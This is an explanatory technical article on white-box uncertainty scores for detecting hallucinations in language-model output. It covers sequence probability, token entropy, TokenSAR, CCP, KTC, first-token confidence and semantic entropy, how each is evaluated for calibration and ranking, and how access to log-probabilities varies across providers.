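# White-box uncertainty scores for detecting hallucination in generated text: calibration and ranking

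## Hallucination, token probabilities and the two tests of a detector

Given a prompt, a large language model generates text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The resulting text usually reads well whether or not it is true, and researchers call fluent but false output a hallucination. One family of detection methods, called white-box methods, looks for hallucinations using these probabilities or the internal quantities behind them. Each method produces a single number, either an uncertainty score, meant to be high when the output is likely wrong, or a confidence score, meant to be high when it is likely right.

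White-box uncertainty scores are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that companies run these models at too large a scale to check every output by hand, and that reading a random sample is unlikely to be enough where errors have serious consequences. A score for every response lets people read the doubtful ones first. It needs no reference text or internet access, and when it comes from the probabilities of a single response, it adds almost no computation to generating that response. However, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, white-box and otherwise, in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and found that their link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

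### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. True output can therefore be a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Following earlier work, Agnimo and colleagues classify hallucinations by the evidence the output should have been based on.

An intrinsic hallucination lacks support in the text supplied to the model. Suppose a model has to translate the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um neun Uhr ab" and writes "The train leaves at nine from platform four." The German sentence doesn't mention a platform. An extrinsic hallucination lacks support in what the model should know from training. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, with no text to consult, and answers "Charlotte Brontë". George Eliot wrote it, and the training text of any large model will have contained that fact many times.

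Suppose the train does leave from platform four. The translation is then true but still an intrinsic hallucination. It would not count as a hallucination under the definition Bouchard and Chauhan use, which covers only nonfactual content. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), draws a similar line between "factuality hallucination", which is output that contradicts or invents facts, and "faithfulness hallucination", which is output that departs from the instructions, the supplied context or its own logic. A chain of reasoning that contradicts itself is a faithfulness hallucination, though no outside text is needed to detect it.

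Extrinsic hallucination is hard to test because nobody can easily list the facts a model should have learned in training. HalluLens, a benchmark that Agnimo and colleagues use, takes Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text. One of its tasks consists of questions about things that do not exist, and a response counts as an error if it accepts the false premise, whatever else it claims. For intrinsic hallucination, they use RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the supplied text or goes beyond it. One marked passage is enough for the whole response to count as a hallucination. Changing the definition of hallucination can therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors.

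### How a model assigns probability to text

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities with that token in the context. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the output.

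*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two stages of generation. The model produces the token probabilities, and the decoding rule introduces any randomness in choosing among them. If the rule always takes the top token, the model should give the same answer every time, even if that token has a probability of only 0.1 and many others are almost as likely, so a repeatable answer is not necessarily a confident one.

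A token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output follows from the definition of conditional probability: the chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2$ for a two-token output. Then

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

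Treat that pair as a single event, apply the rule again for the third token, and continue to the last, number $T$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of the answer. This does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each probability already takes account of all the text before it. If the model gives "George" 0.70, then "Eliot" 0.95, then the end marker 0.90, the probability of the answer, called the sequence probability, is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.60. Software normally stores the logarithm of each token probability, called the log-probability, or "logprob" in the providers' documentation, because products of many numbers below 1 soon become too small to handle and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

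The product of token probabilities shrinks as a sequence gets longer. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of about 0.005, although every token was fairly likely. Bouchard and Chauhan note that a long sentence therefore scores worse than a short one with the same meaning. Several scores average over tokens for this reason.

Because each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, the later tokens of a wrong answer can have high probabilities. Suppose the model had begun its answer with "Charlotte". The next token, "Brontë", might well get 0.98, but that reflects which surnames follow "Charlotte" in writing about novelists and has little to do with who wrote *Middlemarch*. Any uncertainty about the author would have shown up in the first token's probability.

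### Who can see the probabilities

Access to a model can be full or partial. Anyone who runs a model with open weights (parameters that are free to download) has full access. They can read the full set of probabilities at each step, the attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step, and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute. They can also compute token probabilities for existing text. Agnimo and colleagues needed to do this for RAGTruth, which contains annotated responses but no probabilities, because the annotations would not apply to newly generated responses. They ran each prompt and its existing response through the model that had written the response and recorded the probability of every token, a procedure called teacher forcing. RAGTruth covers six models, of which they used the three small ones with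 open weights, a Mistral model and two from the Llama 2 family.

Providers of commercial models decide what their programming interfaces return. Where OpenAI's *Create a model response* allows for log-probabilities, the reply includes one for each generated token and one for each of the top alternatives at that position. Some authors call this grey-box access. It is enough to compute the sequence probability, but not for methods that need the whole vocabulary's probabilities or the model's internal states. Without any probabilities, only black-box methods are possible, most of which ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

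Bouchard and Chauhan were already noting in 2025 that many interfaces withhold token probabilities. In 2026 the large providers closed more of the window.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless "reasoning effort" is set to "none". This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Log-probabilities are therefore available only for some of the cheaper models, and only with reasoning switched off. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, does not mention log-probabilities.

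Support for log probabilities can also be unreliable even where it nominally exists. In a forum thread about earlier models, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user sent the same requests to several of them. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user requested two or more. Another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from the smaller version of that model.

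Google introduced access to log-probabilities for its Gemini models, then removed it for newer models, in about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. By April 2026, users were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for log-probabilities. J_Kvt then asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the interface was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and this one covers only the 3.X generation, but it agrees with the error message users were getting.

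Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets code written for OpenAI's interface call the Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty in its reply. This doesn't establish whether Anthropic's native interface returns them.

Outside researchers who want to study white-box scores therefore mostly have to use open-weight models. Ou and colleagues, for instance, ran their experiments on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. For the most part, only the companies that run the strongest commercial systems can check whether a finding also holds for those systems.

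### Why spread-out probability might signal a hallucination

If a model has learned the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century painter, it might put a probability of 0.95 on that year, treated here as one token for simplicity. A model that has not learned the date still has to write a year, so its probability is spread over dozens of candidates, and the one it writes may have had a probability of 0.04. The low probability is a sign that the model is guessing, and Kang and colleagues base their case for detection on this link. They cite evidence that uncertain models tend to produce a plausible false answer when they could have admitted ignorance. They call the relevant kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and that more training data could in principle remove it.

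A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next, not whether the resulting statement is true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and would open with "Canberra" with probability 0.45, with "The" (as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra") with probability 0.35, and with "It" (as in "It is Canberra") with probability 0.15. No single wording has a probability above 0.45, but if those openings always lead to those sentences, the model would name the right city at least 95% of the time. A score based on the probability of the one output the model wrote counts uncertainty about phrasing as uncertainty about the answer.

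Questions with many good answers cause the same confusion. Even a model with perfect information about French rivers should spread its probability across many answers to "Name a river in France". Kang and colleagues classify such cases as aleatoric uncertainty, the variability that would remain however much the model learned. A low sequence probability can come from gaps in what the model has learned, a choice of wordings, a choice of valid answers or length, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. Later researchers designed their scores largely to isolate the uncertainty caused by gaps in learning.

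Conversely, if a misconception is common in the training text, a model may assign a probability of 0.95 to the false answer, and the spread of probabilities will not reveal the error. Ignorance tends to show in the probabilities, but a firmly learned mistake may not. How often hallucinations come from such mistakes is an empirical question.

Agnimo and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition of uncertainty in language generation. Some scores describe how varied the model's answers to a question would be, while others describe one particular answer. Studies commonly test both kinds of score against the quality of the answer the model actually gave.

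### From a score to a flag

To act on a score, someone has to pick a cut-off. Bouchard and Chauhan put every score on a confidence scale from 0 to 1 and flag a response as a hallucination when its confidence $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag } y \text{ if } s(y) < \tau.$$

Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the answers at 0.90 and 0.30 are wrong. If a detector flags every answer with confidence below a threshold $\tau$, setting $\tau = 0.5$ flags only the answer at 0.30, which catches one of the two errors and raises no false alarms. Catching the error at 0.90 requires a threshold above 0.90, which also flags the correct answers at 0.70 and 0.60 because their confidence is lower. Where to set $\tau$ depends on whether missing an error is worse than checking a correct answer.

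There are two ways to ask whether the scores are any good.

The first test is whether confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. If about 80% of the outputs with a confidence of about 0.8 are correct, and confidence matches accuracy in the same way at every other level, the score is calibrated and a user can read it as the chance that an output is correct.

The other test, called ranking or discrimination, is whether wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence values.

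A score can pass either test and fail the other. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a score of 0.8 for every answer matches the accuracy exactly but doesn't help find the 20 wrong ones. A score of 0.03 for each correct answer and 0.02 for each wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.025 separates the two groups perfectly.

Which test matters depends on how the detector is used. A reviewer with time to read 50 answers out of 1,000 needs good ranking and can ignore the scores' actual values. A hospital that wants to release answers unread only when they have at least a 95% chance of being correct needs the values to match the actual chance of being correct. It also needs good ranking, or hardly any answers will reach that threshold. Researchers have not given the two tests equal attention. The survey by Ou and colleagues sorts methods partly by how their performance is evaluated,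 and its entries for sequence probability and the simplest related methods list only ranking.

Both tests also require every output to be labelled right or wrong, whether by a human, by comparison with a reference answer, or by another model. Agnimo and colleagues cite recent work showing that the choice of labelling method, called the correctness function, can change which score appears best.

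## Scores from the token probabilities of a single output

The white-box scores that need the least computation use numbers the model has already computed while generating a single output. For example, a model might write "The bridge opened in 1937" with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.35, counting each word and the year as one token and ignoring the end-of-output token. The model is seriously uncertain only about the year, so a good score should depend strongly on the year's probability and weakly on the others.

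### Product, average and minimum

Benchmarks usually list the score built on the sequence probability as MSP. For the bridge sentence, the product of the token probabilities is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.98 \times 0.35 \approx 0.235.$$

Suppose the model answers a different prompt by stating the same fact in a longer sentence, "The bridge first opened to traffic in the year 1937". The year again has a probability of 0.35, and the nine other tokens have 0.90 each. The product drops to 0.136 because of the added length, although the year is no more doubtful than before.

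The usual remedy is to average. The length-normalised log-probability is the mean of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t.$$

Its exponential, $e^{\ell}$, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the reciprocal, $e^{-\ell}$. For the bridge sentence, $\ell$ is −0.290, the geometric mean is 0.748 and the perplexity is 1.34. All three always rank outputs identically, whichever one a study uses, except that perplexity reverses the order because it is an uncertainty score.

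A geometric mean of 0.748 does not show that the date is doubtful. Five tokens with a probability of 0.748 each would get the same score, though none would be more doubtful than the rest. Padding also raises the mean, as in the longer sentence about the bridge, which scores 0.819.

The minimum token probability, $\min_t p_t$, is 0.35 for both sentences. The least probable token here is the year, but an unusual adjective would lower the score in the same way. The minimum also tends to fall with length, because a longer output is more likely to contain at least one improbable token.

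| Output | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937 | 0.235 | 0.748 | 0.35 |
| The bridge first opened to traffic in the year 1937 | 0.136 | 0.819 | 0.35 |
| The bridge opened in 1936 (wrong, with the year at 0.25) | 0.168 | 0.700 | 0.25 |

In this invented example, the product ranks the wrong sentence above the longer correct one, while the other two scores rank the wrong sentence last. Results on real data are more mixed. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the geometric mean with the minimum on six question-answering benchmarks, using Gemini 1.0 Pro. With the threshold tuned for each score, the minimum did better on the two multiple-choice sets and the two sets of open factual questions, while the geometric mean did better on the two sets of arithmetic problems.

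### Entropy over the alternatives

The product, average and minimum depend only on the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the ones it might have written. At position $t$, with $p_t(v)$ the probability of token $v$ from the vocabulary $V$,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose the candidates after "The bridge opened in" were "1937" at 0.35, "1936" at 0.25, "1938" at 0.20, "May" at 0.10 and "San", as in San Francisco, at 0.10. With natural logarithms, the entropy at this position is 1.50. If a single alternative held all the remaining probability at each earlier position, the entropies of the first four tokens would be 0.33, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. The mean over the sentence is then 0.52 and the maximum is 1.50. The mean dilutes the uncertainty about the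 year, much as the geometric mean of the token probabilities does. The maximum, like the minimum probability, can indicate high uncertainty when only the choice of words is uncertain.

Entropy does not depend on which candidate the model writes. If "1936" had held 0.99 of the probability and a random draw had produced "1937" at 0.01, the entropy would have been only 0.06, even though the written token was very improbable. This can happen when the decoding rule samples at random, but not when it always takes the top token.

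Since the mean and the maximum fail in different ways, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combined them. They first collect token entropies from a reference set of responses. Let $F(h)$ be the share of those entropies that are no higher than $h$. Their "Calibrated Entropy Score" is

$$\sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \times F(h_{\max})},$$

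where $\bar{h}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the mean and maximum entropy of the new output. Despite the name, the result is not the probability of an error.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on eight question-answering datasets and ten models, with 500 responses for each pairing and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge of correctness. They measured ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random correct output gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. For both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the combined score beat perplexity on five of the eight datasets and lost on three, and no gap was much above 0.02. Even these differences are uncertain, because they used the same 500 responses to obtain the reference entropies and to test the score. They also warn that the score loses power on outputs of fewer than ten tokens, and many factual answers are that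 short.

### Working from the top few log-probabilities

Commercial interfaces return too few log-probabilities to compute the full entropy. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, simply cut the sum short after the $K$ most likely tokens:

$$\tilde{H}_K = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

A common alternative is to rescale the top $K$ probabilities so that they sum to 1 and then compute the entropy. For the year in the bridge sentence, with $K = 3$, the truncated sum is 1.04 and the rescaled entropy is 1.07, compared with an entropy of 1.50 for the full set of candidates.

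The two versions give very different values when probability is spread over a very large number of tokens. If the ten most likely tokens had a probability of only 0.001 each, the truncated sum for $K = 10$ would be 0.07, which looks like near-certainty. The rescaled entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens.

Moslonka and colleagues bound the entropy lost to truncation. If the missing tokens have total probability $Q$ and the decoding rule allows at most $n$ of them, the missing entropy is at most $Q(\log n - \log Q)$. In the bridge example, $Q$ is 0.20 and $n$ is 2, so the bound is 0.46. This equals the actual shortfall because the two missing candidates are equally likely.

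On 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, they found that the median missing probability fell below 0.0001 by $K = 10$. Little probability is therefore missing for a typical token, but the median is a poor guide to the minority of positions with many plausible continuations, which a detector most needs to measure well.

These scores are now easy to compute when log-probabilities are available. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that computes the sequence probability, the geometric mean and minimum of the token probabilities, and the mean and maximum top-$K$ entropy from one generated response.

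### Weighting tokens by relevance

None of the scores so far treats "1937" as more important than "in". Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* that this is a mistake. In their example, a model answers the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" with "density of an object". "Density" is the answer, yet "of" can contribute most of the measured uncertainty. In answers from the model OPT-13B to reading-comprehension questions, they found that tokens with little bearing on the meaning made up most of the text and contributed most of the total uncertainty.

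Their remedy, TokenSAR, measures how much each token matters by deleting it. A separate similarity model compares the prompt and answer before and after the deletion and returns a similarity $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The token's relevance is $R_t = 1 - g_t$. TokenSAR then divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights sum to 1, and uses them to average the negative log-probabilities:

$$\text{TokenSAR}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t}{\sum_{j} R_j}\,(-\log p_t).$$

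Suppose the relevances in the bridge sentence are 0.02, 0.08, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.60. The year then has a weight of 0.75, and TokenSAR is 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the plain average. On a probability scale, TokenSAR becomes 0.44, while the geometric mean was 0.748. The score again reflects the uncertainty about the date, and adding filler words would barely change it.

The measured gain was smaller than the example suggests. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models of 13 to 33 billion parameters on two sets of questions. TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.675 for the unweighted sum of negative log-probabilities. They averaged each score over five sampled answers and judged the correctness of a sixth, so the figures don't show how well TokenSAR works on a single output.

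Better relevance estimates wouldn't fix one limitation of TokenSAR. A highly relevant token can have a low probability only because a good synonym was also likely. Suppose a biography says someone studied "painting" and the main alternative was "art". Deleting "painting" changes the meaning a great deal, so TokenSAR gives the token's uncertainty a high weight, even though that uncertainty has little to do with the facts.

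### Sorting the alternatives by what they would change

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, look at which alternatives the model gives probability to. A model can spread its probability over different things to mention next, such as the year or the place, over different wordings, or over competing values of one fact, such as 1936 and 1937. Only competition between values suggests that the claim might be false, and their score, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to measure only that.

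The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the output into short factual claims and matches each claim to the words that express it.
2. For each word, CCP takes the ten most likely candidates, including the word the model wrote, and substitutes each in turn.
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier trained to compare two passages, checks each substituted version against the original. It labels the new version as entailing the original, contradicting it, or neutral.
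4. CCP divides the probability of the entailing candidates by the probability of the entailing and contradicting candidates together. Neutral candidates drop out.

With $E$ for the entailing candidates and $C$ for the contradicting ones, the formulas for a word and for a whole claim are

$$\text{CCP}(w) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E \cup C} p_k}, \qquad u(\text{claim}) = 1 - \prod_{w \in \text{claim}} \text{CCP}(w).$$

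In the bridge sentence, "1936" and "1938" contradict "1937". "May" and "San" would probably count as neutral, since the bridge could have opened in San Francisco in May 1937. CCP for the year is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20), or 0.44. Function words such as "The" and "in" get a CCP of 1 by rule. If the alternatives to "bridge" and "opened" are all synonyms, those words also get 1, and the uncertainty of the claim is 0.56.

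If "May" and "San" had shared all of the remaining 0.65, the year's own probability would still be 0.35, and every earlier score based on the written tokens would be unchanged. CCP would be 1, because no other year would have any probability.

The score depends on the NLI labels, which are sensitive to how much text the classifier gets. In the paper's tests, AUROC was highest, at 0.66, when the classifier got the claim's own preceding words. It was 0.64 with single words and no context. With the whole preceding sentence it fell to 0.59, because the classifier labelled too many substitutions as entailing.

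#### The biography experiment

Fadeeva and colleagues asked models for biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split each model's English texts into claims, with totals ranging from 1,407 to 3,875 per model. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia, labelled each claim as supported or not. Two people also checked 100 claims from one of the models, Vicuna 13B, against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both agreed.

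The table gives AUROC for separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Vicuna 13B, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Sequence probability of the claim | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

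CCP led in every column. Its margin was smallest for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose interface returned only five candidates per position. On an open model, reducing the number of candidates from ten to five lowered CCP's performance by about 0.02. On the human labels, CCP beat FactScore, which had an AUROC of 0.72 despite its access to Wikipedia. But that comparison used only 100 claims, about 30 of them unsupported, which is too few to establish that a probability score can replace a fact-checker.

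Individual scores could be badly wrong in either direction. The claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute had an uncertainty of 1.0, but annotators judged it true. The claim that Van Gogh was a pastor had an uncertainty of 0.14, but annotators judged it false.

#### How CCP compares now

Those results came from models of 2023 and 2024, and the ordering has largely held on newer ones. *Kernel Token Contradiction*, by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), covers 16 models and 9,359 human-labelled claims in English, French, German and Spanish, and CCP still had the highest AUROC of the methods tested. On the same group's earlier benchmark, *MUCH* (2025), which has mostly automatic labels, CCP reached 0.772, a version of TokenSAR adapted to claims 0.746, and a plain likelihood score 0.732. CCP's extra steps therefore add about 0.04 over the likelihood score, which takes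 almost no computation.

Measurements of CCP's running time differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it increased running time by 8% with their standard NLI model and by 3% with a smaller one. On *MUCH*, computing CCP took 124% as long as generating the text, and the adapted TokenSAR took 22%. The two groups used different hardware and batching, and neither group's figures will probably be the same on another system.

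Dentan and colleagues propose a way to separate contradictory candidate tokens from compatible ones without an NLI model. In their example, a model writing a product description has produced "1," and must continue the price. If "699" and "499" are both likely, the price is uncertain, whereas a later choice between "an" and "the" affects only the phrasing. The method counts which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Two prices appear next to the same tokens and can replace each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. It treats words with different neighbours as compatible.

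The resulting score, KTC, lowers the top-$k$ entropy according to how compatible the candidates are. KTC equals the ordinary rescaled entropy when all the candidates contradict one another, and falls towards zero as they become compatible.

KTC came second to CCP on AUROC but did better on the claims that each method ranked as most suspicious. At thresholds that caught no more than a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP. KTC added 5.6% to generation time on an ordinary processor, while CCP added 46% on a graphics card for a similar AUROC. These results use each method's best settings, which were chosen on the test data from 30 options for KTC but only 18 for CCP. When KTC was rerun with its eight best settings on a larger, automatically labelled set, it still needed less computation for a given accuracy.

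An ablation in the same paper tests how much separating facts from wording helps. Plain top-$k$ entropy had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.452, a measure that summarises what share of flags are correct at each level of coverage. Contradiction information without the probabilities scored 0.404, and adding it to the entropy raised the score from 0.452 to 0.476, so most of the signal was already in the entropy.

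### Confidence at the first token

For a short factual answer, it may be enough to look at the first token, where doubt about the author of *Middlemarch* would show up. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, define first-token confidence from the 100 most likely candidates at the first token of the answer. They rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy $H$, and divide by its maximum:

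$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The result ranges from 0, when all 100 candidates are equally likely, to 1, when one has all the probability. It is not the probability that the answer is correct. If a model answered with only the year and its probability was split five ways as in the bridge example, $\varphi$ would be 0.68, although the year had a probability of 0.35.

They asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) 1,000 questions sampled from each of PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered from memory, and a larger Qwen model judged their answers against accepted ones. First-token confidence had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on PopQA, where the models got 19% to 27% of questions right, and 0.73 to 0.79 on TriviaQA, where they got 52% to 64% right.

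The main comparison was with a relative of semantic entropy that generates ten more answers, groups them by meaning, and counts how many agree with the original. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, this method had an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.820 for first-token confidence. First-token confidence scored higher in all six, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly matched. Even a rough match is notable, because first-token confidence requires one generated answer and the other method requires eleven. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty.

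Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the score merely reflected answer length. After they controlled for correctness, its correlation with length almost disappeared on PopQA, but a correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral.

The study does not compare its first-token score with sequence probability or perplexity, the most obvious alternatives, which also need only one answer. It therefore cannot show that scoring the first token works better than scoring the whole answer. The method also assumes that the response begins with the answer. It skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", so in "The bridge opened in 1937" it would measure the choice of "The", four tokens before the year.

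### Learning which doubts matter

The alternative to choosing a formula by hand is to fit one to labelled answers. Moslonka and colleagues begin with the mean truncated entropy over the whole output, which they call the entropy production rate (EPR). Their learned version breaks this into parts. Let $s_{k,t} = -p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}$ be the contribution of the candidate ranked $k$ at position $t$. For each rank, the method computes the average contribution over the output, $\bar{s}_k$, and the largest:

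$$\text{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\, \bar{s}_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_t s_{k,t}.$$

Logistic regression sets the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The averages capture uncertainty throughout the answer, and the maxima capture a single uncertain token, such as the year in the bridge sentence. Because each rank has its own weight, the detector can treat two leading candidates with similar probabilities differently from a long tail of unlikely ones.

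The experiments used four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with answers sampled at random. A Gemma model judged correctness and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. With the top 15 log-probabilities per token, plain EPR had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, and the learned version had 0.82 to 0.86. Performance levelled off at about the top eight to ten log-probabilities, so an interface that returns ten per token is enough for nearly the best performance.

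The learned detector kept some of its advantage over plain EPR when its weights were trained only on TriviaQA and applied to another dataset, WebQuestions. It still beat EPR for all four models, by between 0.01 and 0.07, though its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.73. A third test used 50 questions about a company's annual report, which the models answered both with and without the relevant page. The learned detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 on this test, but the task was to detect whether the page had been missing, which is easier than detecting whether the answer was wrong.

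Even with fitted weights, the score still reflected uncertainty about wording. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms where only the phrasing of the answer was uncertain, most noticeably near the beginning of the output. First-token confidence relies entirely on the first token of the output, so it needs prompts that make the model begin with the answer itself.

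## Scores from repeated samples, self-assessment, attention and hidden states

TokenSAR and CCP are designed to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, using a single output. Other scores compare several answers to the same question to check whether the meaning changes. Still others use the model's assessment of its own answer, or the attention weights and hidden states it computes while generating text.

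### Semantic entropy

The best-known score based on repeated answers is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one in response to the same prompt.

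The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, using length-normalised probabilities, and divide by the total so that the groups' probabilities sum to 1.
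4. Take the entropy over the groups.

With $P(C_k \mid x)$ for the probability of group $k$, the score is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} P(C_k \mid x) \log P(C_k \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked when the bridge opened.

| Sampled answer | Length-normalised probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937 | 0.75 | 1937 |
| It opened in 1937 | 0.70 | 1937 |
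| In 1937 | 0.55 | 1937 |
| It opened in 1936 | 0.65 | 1936 |
| In 1936 | 0.45 | 1936 |

The 1937 group has a total of 2.00 and the 1936 group has 1.10. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.645 and 0.355. The semantic entropy is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. If all five answers had given 1937 in different words, it would have been 0. Entropy over the five separate strings is 1.59 in this example, and it would stay high even in that case.

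A discrete version uses each group's share of the answers instead of the probabilities. The shares here are 3/5 and 2/5, so the entropy is 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well, and it requires only the text.

The grouping can be too strict. When LLaMA 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the answers fell into separate groups and the score wrongly indicated a confabulation.

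Semantic entropy also describes the question, not a particular answer. In the bridge example, it is 0.65 whether the user receives 1937 or 1936.

#### The 2024 result and its limits

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy over the separate strings. The models all date from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, which favours a score designed to detect them.

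Long text needs extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may simply cover different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this score ranked errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

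Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples, so it misses an error that the model repeats every time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often this happens with newer models, using seven datasets and, in most tests, ten samples per question. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group, giving a semantic entropy of zero, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 on every dataset.

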